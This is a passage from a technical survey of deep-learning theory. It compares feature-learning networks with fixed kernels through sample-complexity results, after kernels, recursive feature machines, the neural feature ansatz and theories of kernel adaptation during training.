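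Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed the effect of the linear term in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, for the case where the number of examples, the input dimension and the width $N$ all grow in proportion. For a smooth activation, they proved that the first gradient step is almost a rank-one matrix, so all the units move along nearly the same line. The direction of this line is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, which estimates the target's linear part. If the target depends on only one direction, $f^*(x)=\sigma^*(\beta\cdot x)$, its linear part points along $\beta$, so moving the units towards $\beta$ also helps the network fit the nonlinear part.

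Whether it helps enough depends on the size of the step. With so few examples, the fixed kernels they considered can do no better than the best linear function of the input. A small step, which changes each unit's weights by a vanishing fraction, improves on the random initial features but doesn't outperform the best linear function. With a step larger by a factor of order $\sqrt N$, the trained features outperform it for certain targets. This larger step follows the learning-rate scaling of μP from the section on lazy and rich training. To keep the analysis tractable, Ba and colleagues fitted the output layer on fresh examples after the step.

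Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, used the quadratic term instead. Their algorithm first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels. It then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay chosen to cancel the initial weights so that only the gradient remains. Finally, it redraws the biases at random and trains the output layer with a ridge penalty.

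Their test target shows how this works. For a unit vector $u$,

$$f^*(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z^2-1\bigr)+\tfrac{1}{4\sqrt3}\bigl(z^4-6z^2+3\bigr),\qquad z=u\cdot x.$$

The average Hessian is $uu^\top$, so $Hw=(u\cdot w)\,u$, and the gradient points along $u$. In 100 dimensions, a random unit vector $w$ typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with $u$, so the signal is small, of order $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over $n$ examples leaves a random error with length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal exceeds this error when $n$ is larger than about $d^2$, which is 10,000 examples for $d=100$.

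After this step, the hidden units respond almost only to the relevant directions. If there are $r$ of them and the target is a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of examples needed is of order

$$d^2r+d\,r^p$$

instead of the $d^p$ that a kernel needs. With $d=100$, $r=1$ and $p=4$, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. The factor $d$ in the second term appears because both stages use the same data, and drawing a new sample for the second stage removes it. The $d^2$ may not be necessary either. Damian and colleagues point out that another algorithm learns quadratic targets of this kind from order $d$ examples.

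The test used $d=10$ and networks of 100 and 1,000 units. The network's excess error dropped from 1, the error of predicting zero, to nearly 0. The NTK and random-feature models learned only the quadratic half of the target and stopped at an excess error of about 0.5.

The learned features also worked for a second task, a pure cubic function of the same $u\cdot x$. The researchers trained the network on the target above, then retrained only the output layer on the cubic. After at least $d^2$ examples of the first task, a constant number of examples of the second was enough to make progress. After $d$ or fewer, the second task took about $d^3$ examples, as it would for a kernel trained from scratch.

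The proof requires Gaussian inputs and an $H$ of rank $r$, which means the quadratic part involves every relevant direction. The guarantee fails without the rank condition. For example, a pure Hermite polynomial of degree $p>2$ in one direction $u$ has zero average Hessian, and the first gradient contains almost no information about $u$. For such targets, Damian and colleagues give a lower bound of roughly $d^{p/2}$ examples for gradient-based methods, or about a million when $d=100$ and $p=6$. The bound is heuristic because it treats sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

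### Staircase targets

A network can also find relevant coordinates one after another if the target has a suitable structure. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three unknown coordinates in a string of $d$ random signs:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

Any method that fits a linear combination of fixed features needs at least order $d^3$ examples to learn either $h_1$ or $h_2$. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent in the mean-field regime learns $h_2$ from order $d$ examples but can't learn $h_1$ from that many.

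A simplified calculation explains the difference. If we ignore the network's own output, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on coordinate $i$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[f^*(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)]$. At $w=0$, $\sigma'$ is constant, so the gradient is proportional to the average of $f^*(x)\,x_i$. For $h_2$, this average is nonzero only for $z_1$, so the weight on $z_1$ grows first. Then $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ contains a term proportional to $z_1$, which combines with the $z_1z_2$ term of $h_2$ to give the weight on $z_2$ a nonzero gradient. Once both weights are nonzero, the last term of $h_2$ does the same for the weight on $z_3$. For $h_1$, all the averages are zero at $w=0$, so no weight moves.

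A target written as a sum of products of coordinates has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one coordinate that hasn't appeared before. The function $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has the property, while $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ doesn't, because its last term introduces two new coordinates. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning from order $d$ examples in their setting, and sufficient for all coefficients outside a set of measure zero. The exceptions include some symmetric targets, which have the property but are not learnable.

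Their narrow setting has independent, uniform signs, uses each example only once, and lets the experimenter choose the hyperparameters to suit the target. A target without the staircase property isn't always hard for a network to learn. Damian and colleagues note that the product of two coordinates, known as XOR, lacks this property, yet earlier work had shown that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version from order $d$ examples. They attribute the discrepancy to initialization, since starting the hidden weights at zero hinders feature learning.

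The table compares these results for $d=100$, ignoring constants.

| Target | Gradient-trained network | Fixed kernel | Main assumptions for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | $d\log d$: 460 | More than any fixed power of $d$ | The network is also one neuron |
| Degree-4 polynomial in one direction | $d^2+d$: 10,100 | $d^4$: 100 million | Gaussian inputs; nonzero average second derivative |
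| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ | $d$: 100 | $d^3$: 1 million | Independent signs; mean-field regime |

### Targets built by composition

In all of these examples, the kernel's difficulty grows with the input dimension. Composition can make a target hard for a kernel even when the input is a single angle. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, studied the sawtooth made by applying the same tent-shaped function $L$ times:

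$$\tau(z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12).$$

Each application doubles the number of peaks, so $L$ applications give $2^{L-1}$. A network with $L$ layers of two units can represent the resulting function exactly. But over 98% of the function's variance is in a single wave of high frequency, $2^{L-1}$, whose eigenvalue under the ReLU NTK is proportional to $4^{-L}$.

They conclude that NTK regression needs at least order $4^L$ examples. For comparison, they calculate the minimax rate, which is the worst-case error of the best possible method over a class of functions. For networks of depth $L$ with two units per layer and suitably bounded weights, the best method needs between order $L^3$ and order $L^4$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $L=12$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, NTK regression needs at least about 17 million examples and the best method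 needs at most about 21,000.

The figure of $4^L$ is probably too high for the sawtooth, because it comes from a bound for the hardest function with the same RKHS norm, which may not be the sawtooth. The learning-curve equations give order $2^L$ examples instead, because about $2^L$ sines and cosines have eigenvalues at least as large as the main wave's. This is still exponential, but ignoring constants, it exceeds $L^4$ only above $L=16$.

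The minimax result also doesn't show that gradient descent can achieve the rate, because the method behind the upper bound finds the best-fitting network in the whole class, however much computation that takes. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks on the sawtooth with different widths, depths, activations and optimizers, and none recovered it for $L$ of about 5 or more. The error always stayed near 1/12, which is the error of predicting the mean. On this target, an ideal method beats the kernel, but the networks they trained do not.

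They therefore used a different target, the product of $k$ coordinates in a string of $d$ signs, to compare the kernel with trained networks.

| $d$ | $k$ | Examples | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

An error of 1 corresponds to predicting zero. The kernel's failure is consistent with the learnability budget, since 30 signs have 27,405 products of four. The staircase theorem rules out learning such products from order $d$ examples, but the network had 10,000, more than 300 times $d$, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem. Two values of $d$ are too few to determine how the number of examples the network needs grows with $d$.

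The control targets were smooth waves of frequencies 1 to 5 on an interval. For these, the gap between the network and the kernel didn't grow with frequency. At 5,000 examples the kernel was more accurate, with an error around $10^{-11}$ against $10^{-7}$ for the network, although both errors are negligible in practice.

The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) is closer to the structure of images and language. Each class produces a short sequence of high-level features, each feature produces one of several equivalent groups of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. A deep network can simplify the task by learning which groups are equivalent. Ganguli and Constantinescu call this the work closest to their own, and note that it shows that deep convolutional networks need fewer examples than kernels on hierarchical data. Cagnetta and colleagues compare networks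 with a fixed kernel, while the sawtooth result compares a fixed kernel with the best possible method.

### A separation for every input distribution

The proofs for trained networks described so far each assume a particular distribution of inputs. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proves a separation that holds for every distribution, answering an open question that Feldman and colleagues posed earlier that year.

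The inputs consist of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits each. Every block has its own hidden condition, which requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. Earlier work had shown that any fixed feature map on which linear classifiers can represent all such targets needs at least $2^{cm}$ features, for some constant $c>0$. Barzilai's two-layer ReLU network learns them to a classification error $\varepsilon$ in a time of at most

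$$\exp\bigl(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\bigr).$$

Training again starts with one step on the hidden layer that uses only the sign of each gradient. The gradients are computed with random noise added to the biases. By chance, the noise makes a few hidden units respond only to a small group of positive examples. After the step, each of these units counts the input bits whose values never occurred in its group. If the group is well chosen, most inputs that meet the block's condition have a low count. Stochastic gradient descent on the output layer then combines these counts to approximate the target.

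For large $m$, the number of fixed features exceeds any fixed power of the network's training time. But the result compares training time with the number of features, so it doesn't give the number of examples that kernel regression needs. The network's structure also helps it, because each hidden unit is connected to only one block and the blocks are known in advance. The advantage appears only for very large $m$, since, ignoring constants, $m^{2/3}\log^2m$ is smaller than $m$ only when $m$ exceeds about 24 million. Barzilai's result therefore establishes an advantage in principle, but doesn't predict one on datasets of ordinary size.

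### When the data already point to the target

A kernel doesn't have to discover the relevant directions if the inputs already vary most along them. Ghorbani and colleagues studied inputs with $d_0$ strong directions, whose variance is $v$ times that of the others, and targets that depend only on the strong directions. They proved that a smooth rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the input had an effective dimension of

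$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max(d_0,\;d/v).$$

Learning a polynomial of degree $\ell$ takes about $d_{\text{eff}}^\ell$ examples instead of $d^\ell$. The table shows the effect for 1,024 dimensions, 16 of which are strong.

| Variance ratio $v$ | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

At a ratio of 64, the kernel needs about as many examples as it would if it used only the 16 directions that matter. Increasing the ratio further doesn't help, because the kernel still has to learn a function of 16 variables. If the target depends on only one of those variables, a network can still have an advantage.

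They tested this in simulations with ReLU networks, which the theorem excludes because their kernels aren't smooth. The kernel's error curves for different variance ratios nearly coincided when plotted against $\log n/\log d_{\text{eff}}$, as the theory predicts. The network's error was lower and depended less on the ratio. For networks, the proof covers only how well the best network of a given width can approximate the target, so the evidence about training comes from these simulations.

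The same mechanism may explain why kernels do well on some image datasets. Most of the variation in photographs is in low spatial frequencies, and so is most of the information about what they show. Ghorbani and colleagues disrupted this alignment by adding noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets. On the original images, the network and the kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. The researchers saw the same pattern when they replaced the low frequencies with matching Gaussian noise, both on Fashion-MNIST and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A kernel's good performance on a natural dataset may therefore depend on this alignment, which a change in the data could remove.

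### When learning features makes predictions worse

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, found that fully connected networks made more errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when trained in the feature-learning regime than in the lazy regime. Variation from random initialization can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers averaged the feature-learning networks over several initializations.

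Feature learning often produces a sparse network. With small initial weights or weight decay, the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network gather around a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. This helps if the target depends on only a few directions, but some simple functions need units pointing in all directions. For example, a network without biases can produce a constant function on a circle only if its units are spread evenly around the circle. A network with a few clusters of units produces a bumpy approximation, while the kernel's prediction is smoother.

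They calculated the cost for random targets on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Let $s$ be the target's smoothness, defined so that the mean squared difference between its values at two nearby points shrinks as the distance to the power $2s$. The test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, with

$$\beta_{\text{NTK}}=\frac{\min(2d,\,2s)}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{features}}=\frac{\min(d+2,\,2s)}{d-1}.$$

For $d=10$, the exponents are equal up to $s=6$. For targets with $s$ of 10 or more, they are 2.2 for the NTK and 1.3 for feature learning, so training on ten times as many examples divides the error by about 170 for the NTK and about 20 for feature learning. The derivation isn't rigorous, but its predictions matched numerical tests, including those on constant functions in up to five dimensions.

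Image classes are also nearly constant along many directions, including small deformations such as stretching and bending. The researchers deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position on average, then compared the change in predictions with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the lazy predictor was less sensitive to deformation than the feature-learning one. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't vary the sensitivity while keeping everything else fixed.

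Modern image architectures show the opposite pattern. Earlier experiments found that they become more stable to small deformations as they learn features, and Petrini and colleagues say the reason is still unknown. Convolution and pooling don't simply provide this stability from the start, because the best architectures often lack pooling and aren't stable before training. Petrini and colleagues' evidence against feature learning therefore applies only to fully connected networks on image data.

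### Telling which case a task resembles

A few calculations can help to place a new task before anyone trains a large model.

1. Centre the inputs, rescale them to have equal variance in every direction, and subtract the mean from the labels. Compute the vector $\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ and the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i y_i(x_ix_i^\top-I)$, then repeat both calculations with shuffled labels. If the real vector is much longer than the shuffled one, or a few eigenvalues of the real matrix stand out, the target has a linear or quadratic part that an early gradient step could find. For Gaussian inputs the matrix estimates the average Hessian, while for other inputs it is only a rough guide.

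2. Check how much the original inputs vary along the directions found. If they already have the largest variances, a fixed kernel may need few more examples than a network. If their variances are ordinary or small, expect the network's advantage to grow with the input dimension and with the degree of the target.

3. If no direction stands out, train a kernel on increasing amounts of data. A steady fall in error suggests a smooth target that suits the kernel. An error that stays near that of predicting the mean suggests a hidden interaction, like a product of several coordinates, or a rapidly oscillating function. A network may learn such a target, as it did with the products of signs, or fail as the kernel does, as it did with the sawtooth.

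4. Consider which changes to the input leave the label the same, and whether the architecture accounts for them. If it doesn't, as with a fully connected network on images, train the network again with a large output multiplier and its initial output subtracted. A lower test error in this lazy version means that learning features is hurting.

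## Describing the kernel that training produces

When a network learns the relevant directions of its input, its kernel changes. Researchers can compute the new kernel after training and check whether regression with it reproduces the network's predictions. Predicting the new kernel before training is harder because it depends on the labels as well as the architecture.

### Alignment with the labels

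The usual measure of how well a kernel suits a task is its alignment with the labels. For a kernel matrix $K$ on the training inputs and a vector of labels $y$, it is

$$A=\frac{y^\top K\,y}{\|K\|\;y^\top y}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and the matrix $yy^\top$, whose entries are positive for pairs of inputs with labels of the same sign and negative otherwise. The squared error of a network whose outputs start at zero initially falls at a rate proportional to the numerator, $y^\top Ky$.

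In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2021), Baratin, George and colleagues reported that a network's tangent features align during training with a small number of task-relevant directions. They interpreted this alignment as a combination of feature selection and compression.

Rising alignment doesn't by itself determine which function the network learns. Integrating the training equation from the first section gives

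$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\eta\int_0^T\sum_i\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i-f_t(x_i)\bigr)\,dt,$$

so the kernel at time $t$ matters in proportion to the errors that remain at that time. If the kernel turns while the errors shrink, the final function reflects the biases of many different kernels. If it turns before they shrink, only its final shape matters.

### Silent alignment

A network with three weights shows how the kernel can turn first. Let $f(x)=v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, let the two coordinates be uncorrelated with variance one, and let the target be $x_1$. The kernel is

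$$(v^2+w_1^2)\,x_1x_1'+(v^2+w_2^2)\,x_2x_2'+w_1w_2\,(x_1x_2'+x_2x_1').$$

Suppose all three weights start at 0.01 and are trained on unlimited data with $\eta=1$. At first, $v$ and $w_1$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially, while $w_2$ hardly changes.

| Time | Loss remaining | Kernel weight on $x_1$ | Kernel weight on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
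| 2 | 99% | 0.011 | 0.0055 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| End | 0% | 2 | 1 |

By time 2 the kernel has nearly reached its final ratio of two to one in favour of $x_1$, although the loss has fallen by only 1%. After that the kernel grows almost 200-fold, but its shape changes little. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes only the speed of training, so the network learns nearly the same function as regression with its final kernel. In a linear network with $L$ layers of weights, the same calculation gives a ratio of $L$ to one, so depth strengthens the effect.

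Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, also from 2021. They derived it for linear networks and observed it in nonlinear ones with small initial weights and whitened data (inputs with equal variance in every direction). Unequal variances weaken the effect. If the target is $x_1+x_2$ and the coordinates have variances 4 and 1, the first gradients point along $(4,1)$. The kernel aligns with that direction first, then turns again after the network has fitted most of $x_1$, when the loss is already falling.

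### Regression with the kernel after training

The empirical NTK at the end of training is called the after kernel. A ReLU network without biases can always express its own function with it. If the network has $L$ layers of weights, multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac1L\,\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

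The trained function is therefore linear in the after kernel's features, and its RKHS norm is at most $\|\theta\|/L$. A test is needed to determine whether regression on the training data selects this function or another one with a lower norm.

In *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), Long compared classifiers built on the after kernel with classifiers built on the initial kernel, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The after kernel gave much higher accuracy for some combinations of dataset and architecture. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), describe earlier work as showing that the after kernel matches the original network's performance. Fort and colleagues similarly found that a network linearized partway through training can do as well as one trained in full.

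The after kernel contains information from the training labels. Regression on the same examples uses those labels again, so good accuracy is weak evidence of how many examples the whole procedure needs. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran therefore pretrained the empirical NTK on a fixed number of examples, then measured its error on larger and larger datasets. The error still fell more slowly than the network's. They also found that the kernel kept changing through most of training, so an after kernel from a small training run can't replace one from a large run.

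The after kernel can be informative even when regression with it doesn't match the network. For example, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) reports evidence that the kernel's eigenvectors can reveal feature directions.

### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to adapt a kernel to the labels without training a network. Their recursive feature machine measures distance with a matrix $M$, for example in the kernel

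$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\Bigl(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}\Bigr),$$

which is the Laplace kernel when $M$ is the identity. The algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Fit kernel regression with the current $M$, starting from the identity. Call the predictor $f$.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input at every training point.
3. Replace $M$ with the average gradient outer product, $\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$, and return to step 1.

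The new $M$ stretches distances along directions in which the prediction changes quickly and shrinks them along the others.

Take the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, each labelled with its first coordinate. A Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\tfrac12(x-z)^\top M(x-z))$ keeps the arithmetic short. If $M$ is diagonal with entries $m_1$ and $m_2$, then by symmetry the predictor's slopes have the same size at all four points:

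$$g_1=\frac{2m_1q_1}{1-q_1},\qquad g_2=\frac{2m_2q_2}{1+q_2},\qquad q_i=e^{-2m_i}.$$

With $m_1=m_2=1$, both values of $q$ are 0.135 and the slopes are 0.313 and 0.238. The slope along $x_2$ changes sign from point to point, so the off-diagonal terms cancel in the average. The new matrix has diagonal entries $0.313^2=0.098$ and $0.238^2=0.057$.

| Rounds completed | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Prediction at $(1,3)$ |
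|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.0029 | 0.99 |

The correct value at $(1,3)$ is 1. Most of the improvement in the first round comes from widening the kernel in both directions, since setting both entries to their average would already give 0.75. Most of the reweighting happens in the second round, which raises the ratio between the entries from 1.7 to 285. The initial kernel slightly favoured the relevant coordinate, and repetition amplified this bias.

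The same amplification works on harder targets. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained recursive feature machines to learn the product of four out of 50 input coordinates, each +1 or −1. There are 230,300 such products, so with 50,000 examples the learnability budget limits the first fit to at most 22% of the target. Five rounds were still enough to identify the four coordinates.

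On 121 tabular classification tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported these average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

The 1.6-point gap between the first two rows comes from learning $M$, because the Laplace kernel is the same method without that step. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a gap of 1.4 points on 120 of these datasets. The machines took 40 minutes for all the tasks, compared with five hours for the networks. Since the networks came last in this table, the benchmark is evidence that the algorithm predicts well, but not that it imitates networks.

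In direct comparisons of features on 12 tasks using photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading direction in a trained network's first layer. However, the method learns only how to weight the inputs, so it has nothing that corresponds to the features of deeper layers.

### The neural feature ansatz

The algorithm comes from the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture about networks. A layer with weights $W$ maps inputs $x$ and $x'$ to points whose squared distance is $(x-x')^\top W^\top W(x-x')$, so $W^\top W$ has the same role as $M$. According to the ansatz, $W^\top W$ in a trained network is proportional to the average gradient outer product, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input.

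For one training example $x$ and first-layer weights $W$ that start at zero, it is easy to prove that $W^\top W$ is proportional to the outer product of the network's gradient with respect to its input. Every training step adds a matrix of the form $ux^\top$ to $W$, so $W$ always has this form. The input gradient must then point along $x$, and both matrices are multiples of $xx^\top$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved some cases with many examples, such as a single gradient step from zero. For ordinary training they relied on experiments. In networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing $W^\top W$, which reduces the influence of the random initialization.

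The gradient matrix can also show what a network relies on. One network identified lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but the matrix gave most weight to the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that strict proportionality is wrong even for linear networks. Suppose neighbouring layers start balanced, meaning that $W_lW_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this equality. Substituting it repeatedly into the product of all $L$ layers gives

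$$W_1^\top W_1=(\text{average gradient outer product})^{1/L}.$$

If a network's output is ten times as sensitive to one direction as to another, the gradient matrix weights the two directions 100 to 1. The first layer's matrix weights them 10 to 1 in a two-layer network and 2.5 to 1 in a five-layer one, so no single power in a recursive feature machine's update suits every depth. Weight decay makes unbalanced networks approach the same relation between the two matrices exponentially fast.

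For nonlinear networks, no power may work at all. Tansley and colleagues consider the function $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. Two ReLU units compute it exactly with $W$ equal to the identity. The gradient is $(1,1)$ in one quadrant, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ in two and zero in the last, so its average outer product is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

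The eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and no positive power makes them equal, as they would have to be to match the identity matrix. But the entries of the two matrices have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, because Pearson correlation ignores an added constant. High correlations are easy to get with matrices this small, but the example shows that even a perfect correlation doesn't establish the ansatz. The counterexample is also narrow, since Tansley and colleagues note that wider networks can represent such a function in ways that satisfy the ansatz.

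Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the conjecture with a relation that they could derive. If training with weight decay $\lambda$ has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying this condition by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to $h_i$. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this equation generally agreed better than those of the ansatz. The researchers also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's prediction is almost uncorrelated with the actual weights while the new relation still holds.

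Using the derived relation to update $M$ raised tabular accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.2%. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a likely reason: for kernels that depend on $x^\top Mx'$, both updates sum the same outer products over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. Their equation requires weight decay and convergence, and it constrains the final weights without explaining how training reaches them. *Feature Learning as Alignment* notes that the work introducing the ansatz also did not explain where the correlation comes from. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors.

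### Two theories of adapted kernels

Other researchers derive the adapted kernel from a model of training. One approach describes the networks that very long, noisy training produces, and another tracks the kernel from the first step of training.

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, took the first approach. They consider gradient descent with very small steps, weight decay and added random noise, continued until the distribution of the weights stops changing. That distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior on the weights. For wide networks, they find that the average output still follows the regression formula

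$$\bar f=Q_f\,(Q_f+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, but the kernel $Q_f$ now depends on the labels. When the last hidden layer is linear and has $N$ units, and the output weights have unit scale,

$$Q_f^{-1}=Q^{-1}-\frac1N\Bigl[\delta\delta^\top-(Q_f+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Bigr],\qquad \delta=\frac{y-\bar f}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $Q$ is the kernel from the preceding layer. Subtracting $\delta\delta^\top$ from the inverse enlarges the kernel in the direction of the remaining training error, which helps the network reduce that error. If $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $Q$ and the last term is negligible, the kernel's eigenvalue in that direction grows by a factor of $1/(1-\chi)$, where $\chi=\delta^\top Q\,\delta/N$, so it doubles when $\chi=0.5$.

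At a fixed training error, $\chi$ grows roughly as $n^2/N$, so doubling the number of examples requires about four times the width to keep the kernel equally close to its infinite-width value. Corrections in powers of $1/N$ can therefore fail even in wide networks. For a two-layer convolutional network trained on 1,600 examples, a first-order correction makes sense only well above 633 channels. The full equations were accurate at 320 channels. At small widths, the network's typical test error was about half that of the fixed kernel.

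The comparisons with trained networks used a three-layer fully connected network and convolutional networks with two and three layers, all on synthetic data. In the fully connected network, feature learning increased the variance of the first-layer weights along the target's direction to two to three times its fixed-kernel value and left the other directions unchanged. For a deeper convolutional network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers checked the theory's assumptions but not its predictions. Correlations between layers, and between channels within a layer, were very weak, as the theory assumes. The assumption that each unit's inputs are nearly Gaussian held in most cases but failed for the strongest direction in the first two layers. The theory doesn't cover fully connected networks with standard scaling, because their kernels change appreciably only when the layers have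 very few units.

In some related theories, training only rescales the kernel. Multiplying $Q_f$ by a constant is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by the same constant, so rescaling changes the effective ridge but not the order of the eigenfunctions. Rubin, Fischer and colleagues compared the two views in *From Kernels to Features* in 2025. They found that rescaling is enough to predict the average output of a linear network, but doesn't capture the changes in the kernel's direction that occur in both linear and nonlinear networks.

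In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), Bordelon and Pehlevan described how infinitely wide networks in the feature-learning scaling evolve under gradient descent. For each layer, their theory tracks one kernel that measures the similarity between activations for any two inputs at any two training times, and another that does the same for gradients. These kernels determine the NTK and the output throughout training, while the output errors determine how the kernels evolve, so solving the equations means finding values that are consistent with one another. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel has 100 million entries.

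| | Bayesian theory | Gradient-descent theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Noisy, with weight decay, until equilibrium | Very small steps from random weights |
| Prediction | Final average output and kernels | Output and kernels at every time |
| Kernel stops adapting when | Width is large enough to make $\chi$ small | The output scale makes training lazy |
| Checked on | Shallow networks with synthetic data | Linear and nonlinear networks of limited size |

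Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR and found that the loss and the kernels evolved similarly at different widths. This is evidence that such networks approach a common limit as they get wider, but it doesn't test whether the equations predict their behaviour.

### The order of learning

The fixed kernel's ranking can remain useful after the kernel has changed. Karkada and colleagues developed a Hermite formula that predicts a kernel's eigenvalues from the covariance of the data. They tested whether those eigenvalues also predict learning times in feature-learning networks, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units and μP scaling. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, either on 200-dimensional Gaussian inputs or on CIFAR-5m images, with fresh data at every training step. They recorded how long the error took to drop to 0.1.

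The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the fixed kernel predicts, but the differences in learning time were smaller than in lazy training. Learning time grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ instead of $\lambda^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the polynomial's eigenvalue. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another's takes 100 times as long to learn in the lazy regime but only ten times as long here. Varying the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and data covariance did not change this exponent. With a much smaller output multiplier, the exponent was about $-0.4$, though the researchers suspect that this value depends on other settings.

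For linear targets, a variant of the three-weight network explains the square root. Let the input coordinate $x$ have variance $\gamma$, so that the target $x/\sqrt\gamma$ has variance one. Early in training of $f(x)=vwx$, each weight grows at a rate of $\sqrt\gamma$ times the other weight, because the average of $x\cdot x/\sqrt\gamma$ is $\sqrt\gamma$. The time to learn the target is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt\gamma$, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas with a fixed kernel it is proportional to $1/\gamma$. This argument doesn't cover higher-degree polynomials, for which only experiments support the exponent.

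The experiment measured training time with unlimited data, so it doesn't show that feature-learning networks need as many examples as the kernel predicts. The previous section described targets for which they need far fewer. Each target in the experiment was also a single polynomial in the data's principal directions. A natural target combines many such polynomials, and learning one could change how quickly the network learns the next.

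### Grokking as a delayed change of kernel

Sometimes a network fits its training set early, but its test error falls only much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that such a network first fits the labels with its initial kernel and learns useful features afterwards.

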